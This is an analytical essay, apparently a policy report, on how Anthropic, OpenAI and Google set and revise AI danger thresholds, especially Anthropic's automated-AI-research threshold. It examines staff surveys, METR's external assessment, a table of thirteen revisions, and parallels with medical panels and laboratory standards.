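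Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning, which is much more demanding. In its example, a developer uses 3 times as much computation over a year and its methods become 3 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computation. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two such years of progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

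If computation still grows only 3-fold, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient. At 3-fold a year, that is three years of improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Researchers would have to become more than three times as productive to achieve this, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. The rate of improvement then rises only with the square root of researchers' productivity, so they would have to be nine times as productive to improve methods three times as fast.

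In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up the improvement of methods by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by a factor of only 1.2. So if Anthropic had chosen the other meaning, an AI model could have reached the threshold while AI was improving 20% faster than before.

Version 3.1 compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The problem was that a model could meet the threshold without any visible acceleration if progress would otherwise have slowed down. Suppose the rate has been 9-fold a year and would fall to 3-fold without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as expected, because 9-fold progress would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9).

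In July, Anthropic decided that such a case shouldn't count. In version 3.4, it kept the comparison with the expected rate and added a comparison with the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much AI involvement. In the example, progress would now have to reach 81-fold a year. Anthropic also now requires that further acceleration "seems likely", rather than that the trend "could lead" to it. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI only offsets a slowdown, the overall rate may stay constant.

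This fits the stated purpose, and an overall rate is easier to check than a guess about a world without AI. But both changes can only make the threshold harder to reach, and the constant rate in the example is less reassuring than it looks because AI would already be doubling the speed of research. If the cause of the slowdown went away, say because more chips became available, progress could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold a year without any new AI ability. A developer that waited for the overall rate to rise would have little time to prepare. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

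### Asking the staff

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a survey of 18 employees, mostly heavy users of the company's coding tool. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. The median respondent reported being twice as productive with it, and the mean was over three times because a few people gave very high figures. A LessWrong forum user, wunan, relayed a critic's suspicion that these figures were inflated.

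For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff and chose a broader mix of people. The main question was whether better supporting software was more than 50% likely to make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling).

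Five of the 16 had initially chosen an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR, one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR examined the survey in spring 2026 as part of an external review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic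 did not have either kind of evidence in this form when it released the model.

The most serious problem with the survey was that its lowest answer option covered every probability from 0% to just under 50%. All 16 people could have believed there was a 40% chance and still given the most reassuring answer. In the earlier example where a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage. That would help, though few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

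The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether its next level of safeguards applied. The key question appeared in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could only reduce the number of such answers. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, an employee may find it harder to defend an inconvenient answer in a direct message than to tick it on a form. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar concern from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about groupthink and professional pressure.

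The sample of 16 was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all had independently answered no, up to 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). A larger survey is feasible, since Anthropic surveyed 132 people for a study of how AI was changing their work.

A larger and better-worded survey would still have relied on the argument that a model unable to replace a junior researcher can't automate research as a whole. METR objects that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for instance if it wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Employees could truthfully say that such a model couldn't replace a colleague, since it couldn't set its own priorities, so the survey could miss the speed-up.

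### How reliable self-reports are

METR's doubts about the survey come partly from its own experiment. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks on their own projects, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had cut the time by about 20%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take 119 minutes with it, while the developers would believe it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

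That result applies to old tools, and newer models are certainly more useful. The effect also became harder to measure with a randomised trial. When METR repeated the experiment, 30% to 50% of developers said they were leaving some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably too low, since the missing tasks were those where AI helped most. So developers may overestimate the gain while a randomised trial underestimates it.

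People may also answer accurately about speed when the threshold depends on the value of their work. METR (2026) separates the two in a May survey. A researcher who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but might never have bothered with nine of them. The gain in value is then much smaller than the gain in speed. It can also be larger if AI lets the researcher do something valuable that they couldn't have done otherwise.

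Cotra's model gives a rough idea of what the reported gains would mean if researchers' productivity had really risen by that much. The table assumes that growth in computation and improvements in methods normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed at which methods improve | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (median for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
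| 4 times (reported for Claude Mythos Preview) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times (needed to double progress) | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times (informal reports in autumn 2026) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The 4-fold gain comes from another staff survey, for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that readers couldn't tell what Anthropic had asked or how long people had spent on their answers. Anthropic did not take the figure to mean that research was moving four times as fast. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, it put the overall speedup at "well short of" 2 times.

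The figure of 12 comes from informal reports by Anthropic staff, which Cotra cites. Taken at face value, it would put the company just past its threshold. If staff overestimated as much as the developers in METR's trial did, the true gain would be 8 times and the overall rate would be 1.9 times the baseline, just short of the threshold. The model is also crude. It ignores, for example, Cotra's point that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining a faster rate takes more and more help from AI.

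### How medical panels use weak evidence

Medicine also relies on expert opinion where data are lacking. In 2009, Tricoci and colleagues reviewed American cardiology guidelines and found that about 48% of the recommendations had only the lowest grade of evidence, such as expert opinion or case studies, while about 11% had the highest. Medicine differs from Anthropic's survey in its rules for choosing the experts, collecting their views and describing how much they know.

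The US Institute of Medicine set standards in 2011 for panels that write clinical guidelines. Members should disclose their financial and professional interests before joining. Panels should avoid members with conflicts of interest where possible, otherwise keep them in the minority, and not let them chair. Funders should have no role in writing the guideline. All 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey worked for the model's developer, and many AI company employees own shares in their employer. But they also knew the model best. Some medical panels let experts with conflicts present evidence but not vote on the recommendation. An AI developer could likewise have its staff describe where a model fails and let outsiders decide what to conclude.

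These standards exist because conflicts are common. In 2013, Moynihan and colleagues looked at 16 publications in which panels had reviewed the definitions of common diseases. Ten proposed changes that would count more people as ill, and only one proposed a narrower definition. On average, 75% of panel members had ties to industry, and no panel had rigorously assessed the harm its wider definition might do. The study can't show that the ties caused the changes. Wider disease definitions bring drug companies more customers, but AI developers avoid obligations when fewer capabilities count as dangerous, so conflicts of interest would probably push AI thresholds upward.

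Panels can also keep a persuasive or senior member from deciding the result. In a method developed by RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, nine experts first rate each treatment privately on a scale from 1 to 9. They then meet, see how their rating compares with the anonymous ratings of the others, discuss the differences and rate again. If at least three still choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9, the panel reports disagreement instead of an average. Anthropic asked only the five outliers to explain their answers. If it had asked all 16 to discuss the question and answer again in private, some of the other eleven might have moved the other way.

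Many panels use a system called GRADE to rate evidence at one of four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Panels lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if they address a different question from the one that matters, or if studies with unwelcome results are likely to have gone unpublished. A panel would probably have rated the Opus 4.6 survey as very low certainty, because its wording may have biased the answers, it covered only 16 people, and it asked about replacing a junior colleague rather than accelerating research.

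GRADE also separates the size of a risk from confidence in the estimate. "The risk is very low" and "we have little evidence that the risk is high" can describe the same data, but only the first sounds reassuring. Panels normally make weak recommendations when the evidence is weak. One of the few exceptions is that they may strongly advise against a treatment that might do catastrophic harm. An AI developer that followed this rule could tighten safeguards based on a low-quality survey, but couldn't use the same survey to rule out a catastrophe.

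### METR's assessment of acceleration

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic thought this made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. A report carried by Webull notes that Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. By this estimate, the models would not have reached the threshold under the April wording either, so the July revision doesn't seem to have changed the outcome.

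METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, checking such claims. Its small team put in the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed around 15 employees and looked at internal data on test results, computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

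The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that old and new models can be compared even if they took different tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. This could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that acceleration elsewhere had been slower, but METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

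The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a recent Anthropic system card put the speed-up at about 1.7 times, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that ability jumped once around Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

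For Anthropic's threshold, the cause matters as well as the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in computation didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This is also an expert judgement, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR made it without unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the large improvement in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

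Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. This is plausible but depends on how one uses the numbers. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.18. The actual rate would then be only 1.6 times the rate without AI, below the 2 times that version 3.4 requires. At the top of METR's interval, a rate of 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.1 times, which meets the threshold.

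METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day, applies the finding to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But Anthropic had said those models hadn't crossed the threshold, and METR thought they might already have done so.

By the standards of medical panels, METR's assessment clearly improved on a staff survey, because the evaluators were outsiders, relied on several kinds of data and gave a range for their main estimate. Anthropic had also given up some control. In the spring it could have vetoed METR's review, although it neither did so nor redacted anything. In November it could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR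 had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore check the calculation with the index, but not the stronger case that METR says it saw, including most of the reasons for the 80% figure.

### A threshold met by expectation

In the week METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had done so. The company wrote that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

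The policy allows this, because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the measurement arrives late. In February, four months into what METR later identified as a period of acceleration, the company's own tracking had shown steady progress. Waiting until the interval around 1.9 excluded all values below 2 could take several more model generations, each better at research than the last. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work and having outsiders review its risk reports. These measures are worth having even if the forecast proves somewhat too high.

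However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than an observation. METR saw Anthropic's predictions for a future model, but the public did not. The company's interests could also bias its forecasts in either direction. Rapid progress may attract investors, while crossing a threshold brings obligations, and understating a risk in a securities filing can have legal consequences. Anthropic could make its judgement easier to test by publishing the index score it expects its best model to reach by a given date, and the score it would have expected without AI's help. METR could compare the first score with the result, and although the second would remain a matter of opinion, Anthropic would have committed to it beforehand.

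## How published thresholds have been revised

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026 and changed the wording twice more by July, each time making the threshold harder to reach. Developers have revised many other thresholds too. These revisions could be threshold drift, but developers also have to revise their policies when they learn something new about a danger, so a revision alone is weak evidence of drift.

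### Why the state of the art ranks last

Laboratories face a similar problem when they decide how accurate a blood test has to be. A 1999 conference in Stockholm ranked the possible grounds for such a standard, from strongest to weakest:

1. evidence of how the test's errors affect patients' health
2. the likely effect of errors on doctors' decisions, which experts can estimate from biological variation or from doctors' own views
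3. recommendations from professional bodies
4. requirements from regulators and from organisers of quality-control schemes
5. the state of the art, meaning what laboratories currently achieve

A second conference, in Milan in 2014, reduced the list to clinical outcomes, biological variation and the state of the art, and accepted that the best basis depends on the substance being measured. Outcome evidence suits HbA1c because doctors act on it at well-studied limits, but many tests have no such evidence.

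A common rule for the second ground is that the instrument should vary by no more than half as much as the patient does. Fasting glucose varies by about 5% within a person, so the instrument may vary by 2.5%. Total variation is then √(5² + 2.5²) = 5.6%, only slightly more than the 5% with a perfect instrument. The rule ensures that most of the variation doctors see comes from the patient, though it doesn't measure harm.

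A standard based on the state of the art doesn't ensure that a test is precise enough for patients' needs. Suppose a substance varies by 4% within a person and measurements from the best instruments vary by 8%. Every good laboratory could meet a standard of 8%, but a result would have to change by about 25% before a doctor could be confident that the patient had changed. With a perfect instrument, 11% would be enough. The Milan statement acknowledges that what laboratories can achieve may be unrelated to what patients need, but argues for using the state of the art anyway because the data are easy to get.

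In laboratories, such a standard at least becomes stricter as instruments improve, whereas a danger threshold that follows the latest models becomes looser, like a moving baseline in an uplift trial.

### When a cutoff should move

Some medical cutoffs are designed to move with the results of the population tested. Newborn screening for cystic fibrosis starts by measuring immunoreactive trypsinogen, a pancreatic protein that is high in most babies with the disease. Several American programmes send roughly the highest 4% or 5% of each day's results for genetic testing, whatever the concentration.

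They do this because summer heat and changes in the batch of chemicals shift the measurement. Suppose the top 4% starts at 60 nanograms per millilitre, and a new batch makes every result read 10% lower. A fixed cutoff of 60 would catch only babies who would have measured about 67 or more with the old batch, and could miss some who are ill. A cutoff at the top 4% would move to 54 and select the same babies as before.

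This is justified because the frequency of cystic fibrosis is stable, at about one American baby in 4,000, so a sudden shift in the results must come from the measurement. Laboratories can confirm this by testing stored samples with both batches, and later diagnoses show whether the programme is missing cases. A percentile is a poor guide when the condition itself becomes common, as fatty liver did in the case of the ALT limit.

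AI developers can make the same check. If better testing software adds 10 points to the scores of both old and new models, raising the cutoff by 10 points keeps it at the same level of ability. If old models score the same as before and only new ones score higher, the new models are more capable, and raising the cutoff would hide that.

### Thirteen revisions

The table lists the main changes to thresholds and the duties attached to them, taken mostly from the change logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "Looser" means a model can do more before a duty applies, or the duty is weaker.

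| Date and company | Before | After | Direction | Company's reason | Was a model close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Ability to replicate autonomously triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more tests and faster preparation | Looser | At the level first chosen, the ability doesn't need stricter safeguards | Not stated |
| October 2024, Anthropic | No threshold for AI research | Threshold for significantly advancing AI development | Tighter | Progress could outpace safety testing | No: doubts began in late 2025 |
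| March 2025, Anthropic | No separate threshold for state weapons programmes | Threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced ones | Tighter | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 safeguards | Not stated |
| March 2025, Anthropic | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Promise to reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | Looser | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Yes: Claude Opus 4, two months later |
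| April 2025, OpenAI | Low, Medium, High and Critical levels | High and Critical only | Unclear | The lower levels played no role in practice | Yes: OpenAI expected dangerous abilities soon |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion among the tracked risks | Usage rules and monitoring instead | Looser | It doesn't fit the criteria for severe harm | Some models had reached Medium |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Autonomous replication among the tracked risks | A research topic without a threshold | Looser | The threat model is immature | At least two models had reached Medium for autonomy |
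| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders under state control | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Looser | Attackers are likelier to bypass filters than to steal the model | Yes: Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans, and separate recommendations for the industry | Looser | Overall risk depends on several developers | Yes, for AI research |
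| April and July 2026, Anthropic | Two years of AI progress in one | Double the overall rate, also compared with the fastest earlier rate | Looser | To capture the start of runaway self-improvement | Yes |
| April 2026, Google | One level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An additional, lower level | Tighter | Weaker abilities can also cause significant harm | Yes: a 2025 model had reached the alert threshold |
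| May 2026, Anthropic | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing scarce experts, for weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Unclear | To match the threat better | Yes: Claude Mythos 5 received extra protections |
| May 2026, OpenAI | Manipulation outside the company's framework | An exploratory category in a second framework | Tighter | Legal requirements | Not stated |

Seven of the thirteen changes are looser and four are tighter. The count understates the shift, because the February 2026 change affected Anthropic's duties at every threshold. In at least four of the seven looser cases, a model was close to the threshold. This timing is suspicious, but companies also have more reason to think hard about a threshold when a model approaches it. Google also added its lower level when a model was close to a threshold.

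Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and obtain the resources to keep running, and OpenAI also downgraded it six months later. Anthropic explains that it adopted its first version to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. This reason concerns harm, but the change log contains no evidence for it. The two companies may have reached the same conclusion independently, but AI companies also borrow from each other. For example, OpenAI writes that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for tracking a risk.

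OpenAI's removal of its lower levels was a smaller change than it appears. The old policy applied its release limit to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if its safeguards worked well enough, even though it had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The new policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk and ends the practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, which OpenAI now calls flawed. Whether this is looser depends on how much evidence OpenAI demands for its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but objects that the policy does not specify how sure the company has to be.

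The case for dropping persuasion is weaker. The old Critical level covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI introduced five criteria for tracked risks: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A campaign that slowly changes public opinion would have trouble meeting the last one. But OpenAI announced the criteria and the removal in the same document, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the criteria first. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but finds the argument for removing it "entirely unpersuasive".

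OpenAI restored manipulation as a category in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework defines no levels for manipulation, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. For other areas, the framework includes a first tier for weaker abilities, somewhat like the Low and Medium levels OpenAI had removed a year earlier.

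The legal document also covers much smaller disasters. It includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One would expect a lower capability threshold for the smaller disasters, since a less capable model could be enough to cause them, but its second tier for biological weapons repeats the framework's High threshold almost word for word. OpenAI evidently didn't set that threshold by calculating how much capability it takes to cause a given number of deaths.

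Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons no longer requires the weapon to be far worse than COVID-19, but it now requires the model to replace an expert whom the attackers would otherwise need to recruit. A model that speeds up work on an exceptionally deadly weapon, while the team still needs its specialist, could have met the old threshold but wouldn't meet the new one. If the model replaces the specialist but the weapon is only about as deadly as COVID-19, it meets only the new threshold. In the change log, Anthropic writes that the new version better tracks "the threat model of concern". To judge the change, an outsider would need to know which current models meet one version but not the other.

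### Keeping the threshold and dropping the duty

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy kept strict standards but no longer promised to meet all of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as its public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection. The new version separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

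Anthropic's own plan and the industry recommendation are similar for known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ much more for automated AI research. The industry recommendation calls for a strong argument that even state-backed teams and malicious insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan consists of security research projects, comprehensive logs, alignment assessments, better testing of safeguards and externally reviewed risk reports. When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, it therefore had to carry out its plan but had no unconditional duty to meet the recommendation.

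Anthropic says it could have kept its old promise by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Its solution is more transparent, because outsiders can compare the two lists and the company has to discuss the gap in its risk reports. However, it offers less protection than keeping the promise would have.

Part of Anthropic's explanation is that the thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models now pass most quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, such doubt meant adding safeguards. That was manageable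 for the ASL-3 safeguards, but at higher levels the same rule could have forced the company to stop on ambiguous evidence.

### Resetting the alarm

Google may update an alert threshold that a model has reached if the model is still "distant" from the dangerous level and its risks are acceptable. That makes sense if the test was too easy, but a developer could repeat the step for every new model. Suppose the alert is at 60% and a model scores 65%, so the developer moves it to 75%. The next model scores 80%, and the developer moves the alert to 90%. Each decision might look reasonable, yet the alert would always be reset to just above the latest model's score. Google's framework doesn't limit the number of resets or commit Google to publishing them. A public log of old and new alert thresholds, with the evidence that the model was still distant, would let others see such a pattern, and Google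 could still withhold the test questions.

### When competitors have weaker safeguards

All three companies can take competitors into account when they decide how much protection a model needs. Their rules differ mainly in who must agree and what the company must disclose.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support this claim.

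Overall risk can rise even if OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than a competitor's. Suppose the competitor's filters stop 50% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 95%. If an attacker tries both models and the filters fail independently, the chance of getting through at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or about 53%. If OpenAI weakened its filters to stop only 60%, they would still be better than the competitor's, but the attacker's chance would rise to 70%. The condition on overall risk should rule out this change, so the clause's strictness depends on how OpenAI estimates that risk.

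Google considers other models, among other factors, when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. Its framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's three conditions, but Google applies the reasoning to external releases. For its main thresholds, Google also prepares a safety case for internal review, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic has no equivalent rule about weakening a particular safeguard. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must use its risk report to compare competitors' models and safeguards, describe the benefits of continuing, and list its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's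 mission, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. None of the three policies requires approval from anyone outside the company's governance.

### When competitors have weaker security

Google's security clause comes closer to a pure state-of-the-art standard. Google recommends a security level for each main capability threshold but may judge other security measures adequate, for example if they are at least as strong as those "applied to other models with similar capabilities". It recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers. If all its competitors protected such models only at level 2, the clause could allow Google to judge level 2 adequate too.

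The reasoning is that thieves who can't steal Google's model will steal someone else's. This is convincing if anyone can already download an equally capable model, but much less so if the other models are poorly guarded and nobody has stolen them yet. Suppose four competitors each face a 10% chance of theft a year, independently. The chance that thieves get at least one model is 34%. A fifth model with the same security raises it to 41%, while one with a 1% chance of theft raises it only to 35%, so Google's extra security would still prevent most of the added risk.

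Comparisons with competitors can also make standards stricter. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and no more expensive to introduce. Two stronger commitments apply to models that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have convincing safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

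Neither commitment covers the case in which one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when developers feel the most pressure. It is also unclear whether the commitments apply yet. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company judged that this model had not met it. Both can be true because the company based its decision partly on future models.

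### The critics and the companies' reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the February rewrite broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Apart from the level of risk, a researcher who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause can't undo that choice when the company withdraws the promise. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

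SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the company's October 2024 policy update, largely because the new policy replaced some precise commitments with more general ones. Anthropic had dropped its sixfold compute buffer, for instance. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

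The last figure shows that having every company copy the industry leaders would achieve little. Scores like these depend on which criteria are chosen and how they are weighted. They also rate documents, so a company that behaves carefully but writes little will score badly. Still, companies generally lacked numerical limits on risk and clear thresholds for pausing development, and those gaps depend little on the weighting.

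Anthropic replies to its critics that one company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on leading models. Google similarly writes that its recommended security levels are effective only if the whole field applies them. Anthropic adds that some protections may be impossible for any company alone, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

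This is a good argument against an unconditional promise to pause. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same policy that the situation the argument describes had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation, to be used only if it showed that a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. The difficulty of the later safeguards is a stronger reason for the rewrite, since such an exception wouldn't help a company that can't meet its own standard even without competitors.

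Anthropic's later conduct complicates the argument. On November 30, 2026, the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in releases is a smaller sacrifice than a pause in development, which Anthropic's chief executive still opposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the July version was still current. A company can thus become more cautious, or end a voluntary pause, without changing its written policy.

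### How to tell learning from drift

In 1997 experts lowered the fasting glucose limit for diabetes because of what they had learned from data on eye damage, which would have justified the change however many patients had results near the old limit. A revision to an AI threshold should likewise rest on new evidence that would support it even if no model were close to the threshold. Evidence that attackers fail at a step where models can't help would meet this standard, but the discovery that every new model exceeds the threshold would not.

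Developers could also apply the old and new versions of a threshold side by side for a while, as laboratories do when they change methods, and publish which models reach each version. If a model reached the old version but not the new one, the company would have to explain why that model was safe.

A long record of revisions would help too. If honest mistakes were equally likely in both directions, the chance that at least nine of ten independent revisions would loosen a threshold would be about 1%. But developers who deliberately start with cautious thresholds should expect to loosen more of them as they learn, so the count alone isn't conclusive. The stated reasons for each change, and how well later evidence supports them, are better evidence.

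Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It has made no such commitment about its capability thresholds. Such a commitment would be hard to enforce, because a company can almost always find another reason for a change, and companies decide on their own revisions. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, OpenAI's leadership decides after receiving advice from its Safety Advisory Group, and Google leaves the review to corporate governance bodies.

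### Rules from outside

California's Senate Bill 53 makes such revisions more visible by requiring large developers to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so ignoring a threshold is riskier than openly changing it. The law requires them to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (in effect, the state of the art), but it doesn't require the justification for a change to rest on evidence about harm.

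The EU's Code of Practice has more influence on the content. Companies that sign it must cover four types of risk, including harmful manipulation, which helps explain why OpenAI brought that category back. They must also define at least one risk tier that the model hasn't reached. This ensures there is always a next threshold, but the Code doesn't specify how far away it should be. Companies must also explain revisions in a change log and give the European AI Office the updated framework.

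One provision lets companies do less, such as skipping independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not have other features that would foreseeably raise the risk. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

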